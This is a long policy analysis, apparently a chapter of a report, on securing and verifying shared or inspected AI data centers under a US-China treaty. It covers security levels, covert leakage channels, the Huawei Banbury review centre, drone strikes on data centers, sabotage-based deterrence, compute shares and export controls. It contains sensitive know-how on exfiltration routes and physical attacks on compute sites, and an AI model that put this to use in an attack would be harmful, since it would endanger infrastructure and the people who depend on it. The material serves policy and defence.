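A site that held American and Chinese frontier models would need SL5, and the industry is well short of it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most were between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. These are outsiders' estimates, since the companies do not publish their levels. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also describes current best practice as falling short of SL5, and Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that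 nobody believed any civilian AI data center could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces.

A first revision of a written security standard now exists. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) say it should defeat institutions with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public. They also want it to keep developers productive, because security is costly. *AI companies aren't planning to secure* argues that strong security is so costly that companies will probably abandon their current plans. A treaty could help by making competitors bear the same costs.

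A jointly inspected site is also harder to secure than an ordinary one at the same security level. A company at SL3 tries to catch the occasional disloyal employee, whereas at a joint site a good part of the staff would be openly loyal to the rival. Evidence of compliance also has to leave the building fairly continuously, and stolen data could leave through any channel that carries it. Harack and colleagues think this risk is partly offset because two suspicious governments might examine these channels more carefully than any company would.

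### What the protections cost

An air gap, meaning no connection to any outside network, stops hackers from reaching the machines remotely. Blocking radio signals and sound is much harder than cutting the cables, and staff can carry things out. Files would arrive encrypted on a physical device, and the sender could also encrypt the key so that only one particular machine in the building could use it.

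The air gap also prevents cameras from sending warnings of tampering outside the site. One compromise is a very simple signal, such as a lamp that both sides can see from outside and that stays lit while the seals are intact. If the lamp could change once a minute without anyone objecting, it could leak about 66 kilobytes a year, enough for 22 pages on training methods, but it could leak almost nothing if every flicker triggered an inspection. Both sides would still have to trust the device that controlled the lamp.

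The two-key encryption that could lock a new model until it passed its check would also make stolen files useless, because a thief would need both keys. Harack and colleagues mention versions with another pair of keys for each group of chips, or an extra key for a neutral party. But the chips have to decrypt the data to work on it, so the encryption protects files in storage and in transit but not during use. Each additional key holder can also refuse to decrypt the files, or might lose the key.

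Mutual code review takes a lot of expert time and shows each side how the other's programs work. Harack and colleagues suggest fully publishing the software that both sides share and offering prizes to anyone who finds a serious flaw. American and Soviet technical teams set a loose precedent by working together on nuclear verification. But neither side would publish its training code or secret tests, which are the programs the other side most wants to read.

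A delayed check exposes only older secrets, and a method may not be worth stealing after a year or two at the pace of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite. But 100,000 chips, each performing 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, can complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 23 days, so a six-month delay would leave time for almost eight such runs before anyone checked the first.

Harack and colleagues also advise states to keep military hardware and other sensitive assets away from AI data centers where possible, so that an inspector counting chips learns nothing else. This is probably the cheapest of these protections for a state building new sites. The rival also learns from this separation which sites to worry about.

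### Huawei's center in Banbury

For more than a decade, Britain reviewed the code in equipment that Huawei, a company it did not fully trust, sold for British telecoms networks. The reviews took place at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, which opened in Banbury in November 2010. Huawei owned the center, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) came to direct its work, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, vetted the staff. According to Verdict, Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible in 2020, said the center legally remained part of Huawei to protect the company's intellectual property.

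In June 2013 a parliamentary committee questioned whether the center was independent enough of Huawei's headquarters and recommended staffing it with GCHQ employees or at least strengthening the oversight, according to the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). An oversight board began work in 2014, chaired by a senior British official with a Huawei executive as deputy.

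The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) gives the fullest account of how the center worked. The center had 39 staff at the end of 2020. They needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort until they received it, typically for six months. In 2020 the staff produced 30 reports, even though the pandemic often kept them out of the secure building.

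Reviews of Huawei's equipment found many faults. In its *Annual Report 2019*, the HCSEC Oversight Board reported no material progress on earlier problems and could offer only limited assurance about the risks. ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports* describes a serious flaw from 2019 that Huawei fixed before anyone exploited it. The NCSC found poor coding practices and did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects.

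Reading source code is of little use unless the equipment runs the same code, so the NCSC wanted an easy way to match the source code in Banbury to the software in British networks. In 2020, ten years after the center opened, Huawei met this standard for eight product builds and promised to meet it for all official releases of its carrier products in Britain from that December. A Verifier would likewise have to establish that the training code it had read was the code that ran, and a rival state might be much less helpful than a company that wanted to keep its customers.

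Huawei could also slow the work down. In 2020 it delivered six of nine requested hardware items late, though the board concluded that this had done no harm. The board considered it unacceptable that a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine. Ernst & Young audited the center's independence every year, but the audit did not cover who could enter the building or get into its computers. No theft of Huawei's code from Banbury has come to light, but the annual audits did not check for one.

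American sanctions undermined the arrangement. In May 2020 the US government tightened its restrictions on Huawei's suppliers, and the NCSC concluded that Britain could no longer be confident of guaranteeing the security of future Huawei 5G equipment, according to Computer Weekly's *Huawei technology banned from UK national comms infrastructure*. In July the British government announced a ban on buying that equipment and told operators to remove what they had by 2027. The sanctions also covered the center, so in November Huawei and the NCSC moved it into a separate company. After 2021 the annual report went unpublished for nearly two years while the work in Banbury continued, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government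 has also ended the oversight board, which the government says "stronger departmental governance arrangements" have replaced.

Banbury is good evidence that outsiders with access to secret code can keep finding real faults in it for years. It is much weaker evidence that rivals can protect their secrets from each other, because the main secret at stake was Huawei's own code, which Huawei had shared to win British customers. Banbury also shows that a country outside an agreement can wreck the agreement. If a neutral center depended on American chips and spare parts, a change in American export rules could wreck its agreement too.

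### Source code and centrifuges

Microsoft has let governments, including China's, read Windows source code since 2003, and later opened "Transparency Centers" for this, including one in Beijing. But Microsoft can tolerate a leak, whereas a state whose model weights leaked would lose what it was trying to protect. After hackers viewed some of its source code in 2020, Microsoft said it did not rely on the secrecy of its code to keep its products secure.

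Urenco, the British, German and Dutch enrichment company, had much more sensitive secrets and failed to protect them. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. He translated documents about centrifuges and visited the enrichment plant at Almelo. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with copied designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan built its enrichment program on them, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Urenco's owners were allies with a common interest in secrecy, but Khan's job gave him access to the documents.

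The centrifuge makers later became more careful. Enrichment Technology Company, which Urenco owns jointly with a French partner, supplied newer plants in France and New Mexico with "black box" centrifuges, which the operators can run without learning how to make them. The sealed room in the Glass Perimeter design, where the Verifier's own computer repeats calculations, uses the same idea.

A sealed computer is harder to accept than a sealed centrifuge, though. The operator of an enrichment plant can measure the uranium going in and out, and the centrifuge retains no valuable information. The Verifier's computer would hold a copy of the Prover's model, so the Prover would have to control everything the computer sends out and make sure nobody removes its memory.

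### A trial with planted secrets

Engineers can test gateways and chips in a laboratory, but Khan's theft relied on a person with permission to read the documents. A useful trial would therefore include inspectors, repairs and ordinary office life. The two governments could fill a small center with fake secrets, such as a worthless model, an invented training method, a set of mock tests and a fictitious military job. Each secret would contain its own random code words, and technicians, inspectors and visitors would see different ones. For a year, agencies from both countries would try to steal as many code words as they could while the center carried out routine checks. The code words the agencies recovered would show what had leaked and by which route.

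An agency might hold back its best methods, since using them would teach the other side how to block them. Prizes for independent teams would only partly make up for this. Even if 20 independent attempts all failed, the true chance of success for each attempt could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A single successful theft gives away a model permanently, whereas an auditor can tolerate missing a small share of violations.

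A leak would show which protections need to change. If the agencies recovered only the mock tests, the Verifier could write new ones for each check. If inspectors brought out the training method, the two sides could rely on automated checks and keep people away from the data. If the weights leaked, neither government should send the center a model it wanted to keep secret.

### Data centers as targets

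On March 1, 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the Gulf. Drones hit two in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another landed near the third, in Bahrain, according to AWS's statement in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called it the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

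The strikes took two of the three "availability zones" in Amazon's UAE region offline. Cloud companies separate these zones so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running, but an enemy can attack several on the same day. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain signal a new* (Kahn, 2026) describes outages that affected banking and payments.

The attacks could disable the data centers without collapsing the buildings. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) says they damaged structures, interrupted power and set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage. An attacker can also shut down a large cluster by hitting its cooling equipment, transformers or generators, and a large transformer can take more than a year to replace. At a treaty site, a strike would also endanger secrets, because firefighters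 and repair crews would have to enter a building whose walls and seals might be broken.

Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. This is another reason to keep military work elsewhere, since a site that served one country's armed forces could become a target for all of that country's enemies. Brookings notes that no agreement with a host government can guarantee a data center's physical safety. Reinforced buildings, underground halls, jamming and air defenses are expensive and may not stop a sustained attack by swarms of cheap drones.

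Concentrating chips in one place increases the damage a single attack can do. A state with 20 equal data centers would lose 5% of its computing power if an attack disabled one, whereas an attack on a single shared training facility could stop all the work there. Small checking centers are much less vulnerable, because building two or three would not cost much, and if one burned down, another could repeat its checks.

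### Whether mutual vulnerability would keep the peace

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that this vulnerability can be stabilizing. Under what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a threatened government could spy on a rival's project and quietly sabotage its training runs, then attack its power supply, and finally bomb the data center. If each side can do this to the other, neither can expect to win by racing ahead, and both have a reason to negotiate.

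Critics reply that the arrangement invites a first strike. Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that would survive an attack and could destroy the attacker's cities. A data center cannot be used to retaliate, and its owner might hesitate to start a larger war over its destruction. The attacker also has a reason to strike early, because once the rival has finished training its model, it can keep copies of the weights anywhere.

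Whether a government would strike depends heavily on how close it believes its rival is to winning the AI race. Suppose it thinks that losing the race would be ten times as bad as the war a strike would start, and that the strike would certainly prevent the loss. It would then have reason to attack if it put the chance of losing above 10%. Inspectors could lower that estimate by showing that the rival's training runs were smaller than the government's intelligence services had feared. Such reassurance would probably do more for stability than the threat of sabotage, and inspections of national data centers could provide it without putting both sides' chips in one building.

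A shared training facility adds a different kind of deterrent, because a participant that destroys it also destroys its own chips. But the losses may be very unequal. In the earlier example of 500,000 American and 100,000 Chinese chips, with 50,000 from each side in the facility, China would lose half its computing power if the facility were destroyed, and the United States would lose a tenth. This deterrent would not apply to a third country with no chips there.

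The owners would want air defenses against any country that might attack the site. But the multi-sovereign strategy relies on members being able to bomb the site as a last resort if the project goes wrong, and reinforcing the building would make that harder. The two governments would have to agree on how strong the building should be before they built it, and they might want protection from different enemies.

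## What each side would gain or lose in the AI competition

Because the United States has far more chips than China, the two countries would give up very different things under the same agreement, even if nobody ever attacked a site. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI also found that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and that their share had fallen over time. The five American companies therefore owned about 14 times as much as Chinese companies did, and counting other American owners would widen the gap.

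Abecassis and colleagues' 2025 figures of 75% and 15% imply a ratio of only 5 to 1. The estimates depend heavily on what is counted. The 5% excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which summarizes a South China Morning Post report, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100s in 2026. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11% when measured by the electricity the chips use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the US government has a credible secret estimate.

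The gap is also wide between individual sites. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest, but it has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

### Equal shares and equal amounts

Suppose one state has 5 units of computing power and the other has 1. If each moves half into a shared training facility, they keep 2.5 and 0.5 units at home, and the ratio stays 5 to 1. If each moves 0.8 units, they keep 4.2 and 0.2, and the ratio rises to 21 to 1. Equal contributions, which may seem fairer, would therefore leave the weaker state with very little computing power if the agreement collapsed.

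The two states also have to decide who may use the pooled machines. The table adds a third rule, under which each state keeps only 0.5 units at home.

| What each state moves | Left at home | Total each can use if access follows contributions | Total each can use if they split the pool equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of its own | 2.5 and 0.5 | 5 and 1 | 4 and 2 |
| 0.8 units | 4.2 and 0.2 | 5 and 1 | 5 and 1 |
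| All but 0.5 units | 0.5 and 0.5 | 5 and 1 | 3 and 3 |

If access follows contributions, the leader keeps its whole advantage in everyday work whichever contribution rule applies, and the rule affects only what each side could do after a breakout. One possible trade is for the leader to keep its 5-to-1 share of the machines but give up its 5-to-1 advantage in a breakout. But the leader would have 90% of its computing power in the shared building and the follower only 50%, so the leader would lose far more if someone destroyed or seized the building.

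The two sides would have reason to dispute the unit used to measure their contributions. Horinger has 170 megawatts of server power and as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). At the rate Scher and Thiergart give for H100s, 170 megawatts would run about 131,000 of the chips. If each side's access depended on its contribution, and the treaty measured contributions in megawatts, China would get credit for about 60% more computing power than it had supplied. American negotiators would presumably want to measure contributions in operations per second instead.

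### The American objection

An American negotiator could object that a shared training facility would give China access to the chips Washington has been trying to keep from it. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Using American chips in a shared facility would help Chinese developers in much the same way, though they couldn't take the chips home. Chinese developers might also learn American methods, and American companies would have to slow down while the two governments approved their training runs.

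Giving each side access in proportion to its contribution would deal with the first complaint. Separate halls and sealed machines would help with the second, but training methods are small enough to leak anyway. The third is harder to answer because any binding cap slows the companies that would otherwise exceed it. This complaint applies equally to a small neutral center and to inspected national data centers, although neither would require anyone to lend out chips.

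In return, the United States would get a limit on China, which a lead in chips does not provide. If each of Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the site can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. Export controls make such runs slower and more expensive, but they don't show Washington what a Chinese developer is training or give it the right to stop the run. An administration that mainly wants to win would find this a poor exchange for its freedom of action, but one that fears a dangerous model from any country might find it worthwhile.

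### The Chinese objection

From Beijing's perspective, equal percentages could make a temporary disadvantage permanent, because China would have agreed by treaty to train with a small fraction of the computing power America has. It would also waste its best advantage, electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of Chinese power generation that could help narrow the gap. If the shared facility used Nvidia chips, Huawei would lose customers it needs in order to improve its own chips.

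For the next few years, however, a frozen gap would probably be better for China than the wider one it can otherwise expect. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and this could fall to around 1% by 2028 without access to foreign memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia in 2028 to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and to get 9 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, for a combined advantage of 99 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of this memory, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

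China would also gain from any cap on the size of training runs. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would apply equally to both countries, so the United States could no longer use its extra chips to train a larger model, though it could still use them to run more experiments and serve more customers.

A forecast that the US lead will grow makes a freeze more attractive to Beijing but less attractive to Washington, which would gain by waiting. Beijing may also be looking further ahead, to Huawei's plan to make up for its older manufacturing methods by stacking circuits vertically. The first AI chip of this kind is due in 2030. If the Chinese government expected this to work, it would want the treaty to recalculate each side's share every few years, much as the United States agreed to renegotiate its votes in Intelsat.

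### Two sets of export controls

Under current law, both governments would have to approve a shared training facility before it could open. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US rule that took effect on November 19, requires a license to knowingly export or transfer advanced chips for data centers that supply significant computing power to companies from China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. The rule applies to such data centers "wherever located".

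The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centers that work as a linked whole count together toward the threshold. The rule also applies when an owner changes how it uses chips it already has, so a data center equipped with American chips could not simply start admitting Chinese developers.

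A checking center with 57 chips would fall well below the threshold, and one with 1,900 would be at about two and a half times the threshold. A facility where Chinese companies trained frontier models would clearly count as supplying computing power to those companies, but it is unclear whether a center that checked samples of their work would.

The rule also requires a license for most advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Companies based in the United States can report their shipments instead, but an international operator could not. This makes Singapore and Malaysia, two of the possible hosts, harder to use.

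Officials will consider applications case by case, so none of this is a ban. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, in January 2026 Washington also stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of H200-class chips to China itself. Sellers must still meet conditions such as independent testing in the United States. An American president who wanted a shared facility could therefore license it. But a later president could refuse licenses for replacement chips, and relations between the United States and China are already poor. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures the day after the rule appeared.

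China had proposed its own controls a month earlier, on October 16, when the Commerce Ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. Exporters must already register transfers of these technologies while the ministries finish the list. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, a large model would face restrictions if it met any one of three tests: 10²⁶ FLOP of training, 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. These are the models an agreement would most need to check.

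Under China's draft export rules, installing a restricted model abroad would count as exporting technology, but letting foreigners use it over the internet would not, a ministry spokesperson told 谢 and 黄 (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. That exemption would not help a neutral center, which needs the weights themselves. Chinese companies could get automatic licenses for models on their own overseas clouds and for computing centers they build and run abroad, but a jointly controlled building would probably not qualify as either. The draft would also ban exports of models trained on the most sensitive national data and of AI agents used in defense, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), so checks on those systems would have to take place in China.

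The Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese model, so the two governments could rehearse every step of a check on it without a Chinese technology license. They would learn whether the procedures work, but not whether the center can protect a secret. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the list as they go out of date, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). If it does, delayed checks of older models would become legally easier.

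### Whose chips the site would use

American chips would be the practical choice for a shared training facility. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. But Washington would then control the supply of spare parts. American guidance from May 2026 allows legitimate data center operators to keep using and servicing advanced chips only "until further notice", and Holland & Knight (2026) point out that it does not define who counts as legitimate. China would be unlikely to move much of its frontier training to machines that depended on permission that Washington could withdraw.

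Using Huawei's chips would reverse the problem, because American companies would have no reason to trust them. The companies would also have to rewrite much of their software to run on them. The chips would also be in short supply, since Huawei would need about seven times what it has at Horinger to provide half the computing power of a site as large as Colossus 2.

The site could instead use both countries' machines, in separate halls, with each country's technicians repairing their own while the other side watched. This would suit a small neutral center, where results from two independent machines could be checked against each other. In a training facility, most developers would probably stay in their own country's hall. The site would then be two national data centers in one building, which would still make inspection easier but would do little to pool efforts.

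Spare chips could protect a small site from political trouble for some time. If chips failed at Meta's rate and one failure in ten destroyed the chip, 100 spares would last a 1,900-chip center about three years. Under the same assumptions, a million-chip training site would need 17,500 new chips every year. Any such site would also depend on TSMC. If a conflict over Taiwan closed TSMC's factories there, neither government could make many replacement chips at home, and both would have a stronger reason to take back their chips from the shared building.

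A training site would need new chips as well as repairs to stay useful. Stanford HAI (2026) estimates that AI computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If that continued, a facility that received no new chips would have only about a tenth of its original share of the world total after two years. Both governments would therefore have to keep sending chips, and each delivery would give them a chance to renegotiate or to withhold the chips.

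### Cost and construction time

Epoch AI puts Horinger's capital cost so far at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. As a rough estimate, a neutral center with 1,900 chips would cost about $150 million at that price, and one with 57 chips about $4.5 million. Shielding, guards and duplicate inspections might double or triple the larger figure, which would still be a small sum for either government.

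A gigawatt training site would cost tens of billions of dollars. Horinger has cost about $38 billion per gigawatt of server power, and Epoch AI's projection for 2028 is almost the same. Both figures are for Huawei chips. A gigawatt of H100s would cost about $23 billion for the chips alone, using the earlier figures of $30,000 per chip and 130 megawatts per 100,000 chips. They would do roughly 60% more computing than the Huawei chips for the same power. Electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour would add about $700 million a year, before cooling.

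Money would probably not be the main obstacle. Epoch AI estimates global capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, so $38 billion is about two weeks of that spending.

Time is a bigger problem. Huawei began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023 and had its first building running in June 2025. By August 2026 the site had reached 170 megawatts, and Epoch AI expects 351 megawatts in early 2028. Each building took about two years from the start of shell construction to full operation. The largest, due in February 2028, should add about 135 megawatts, so crews could reach a gigawatt by building seven or eight like it at once. Because rival inspectors would examine every delivery, three to four years from a signed treaty seems optimistic for a gigawatt site. A small neutral center might take one to two years, and the monitoring equipment would be as likely to cause delays as the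 building.

### What companies stand to lose

An AI company may worry as much about sharing a data center with a competitor as about sharing one with a foreign government. OpenAI has reason to hide its methods from Google as well as from Alibaba, and a shared training facility would put all three in one building. A small neutral center would expose only samples of each company's work, and companies could stay where they are if inspectors visited national data centers instead.

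Companies in a shared training facility would also have to take turns. A gigawatt of Horinger's chips would equal about 480,000 H100s, enough to complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about 48 days if the run used the whole site. If six companies each wanted one such run, the last would have to wait eight months to start. In a fast-moving market, that delay could cost a company more than the training. Auctioning the turns would favor the richest companies, most of them American, while a fixed rotation would give weaker developers the same machine time as the leaders.

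Delays would cost the owners too. If they wrote off $38 billion over five years, each idle day would waste about $21 million, and a two-week argument over a suspicious reading about $290 million. The owners would want a deadline for resolving disputes, but the inspectors would worry that a deadline might make them miss something.

American companies have more revenue to lose than Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A rule that delayed every new model by a month might therefore cost the two American companies about ten times as much as the six Chinese firms. OpenAI rents most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents from Google and Amazon. If frontier training moved to a treaty site, these cloud companies would lose some of their biggest customers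 and would probably demand compensation.

An agreement that moved only the largest training runs to shared or neutral sites might cause less disruption than expected, because most AI computing power probably goes to users other than the frontier developers, and they would not be affected. But Epoch AI thinks the leading developers may take a much larger share within a few years, which would make the same agreement more disruptive if it were signed later.

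### Terms that both sides might accept

Petrie and colleagues' model can show roughly when a bargain is possible. As before, assume that staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe is worth 0, with a 10% chance of catastrophe in a race. If the United States would win 80% of the races that don't end in catastrophe, racing is worth 1.08 (0.9 × 0.8 × 1.5) to the United States and 0.27 (0.9 × 0.2 × 1.5) to China. Since staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each, China would sign on equal terms but the United States would not.

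But the agreement is worth 2 in total and the race only 1.35, so China could make concessions and still come out ahead. A deal worth 1.2 to the United States and 0.8 to China would be better for both than racing. But if each side valued winning at 3, the race would be worth 2.7 in total, and no division of the agreement's benefits would satisfy both. The race becomes worth more than the agreement when each side values winning at more than about 2.2. The inputs are invented, but the example shows that Friedman's doubt about Plan A, that there may be no division both governments would accept, depends largely on how much each thinks victory is worth.

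China's main concession would be to accept America's larger share of computing power. The most useful U.S. offer would be licensed access to American chips in other countries. Before the November rule, forecasters expected Chinese companies to be renting the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s abroad by the end of 2027, about 35 times what Horinger has now. Washington could permit some of these rentals in data centers that both sides inspect if Beijing opened Horinger and its other large sites to inspectors in return. The chips would never enter China, so China could not keep them after a breakout. Chinese companies have already shown that they will rely on foreign data centers when the chips are good enough.

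China would need assurance that the United States could not cut off this access during an unrelated dispute. The November rule gives data centers that already serve Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a license. Under a treaty, access would have to continue unless a violation was found through an agreed procedure. If access stopped without such a finding, China's inspection duties would lapse.

Both governments can still write exceptions for verification into their new controls. The US rule is open for public comment until January 19, 2027, and China has not yet published its final list. Washington could exempt jointly run checking centers from the 12-million threshold, and Beijing could offer automatic licenses for models sent to these centers. Each exception would be a small concession, so agreeing to them would not prove that a larger deal is possible. If either government refused, it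 would be hard to believe that it was ready to share a training site.
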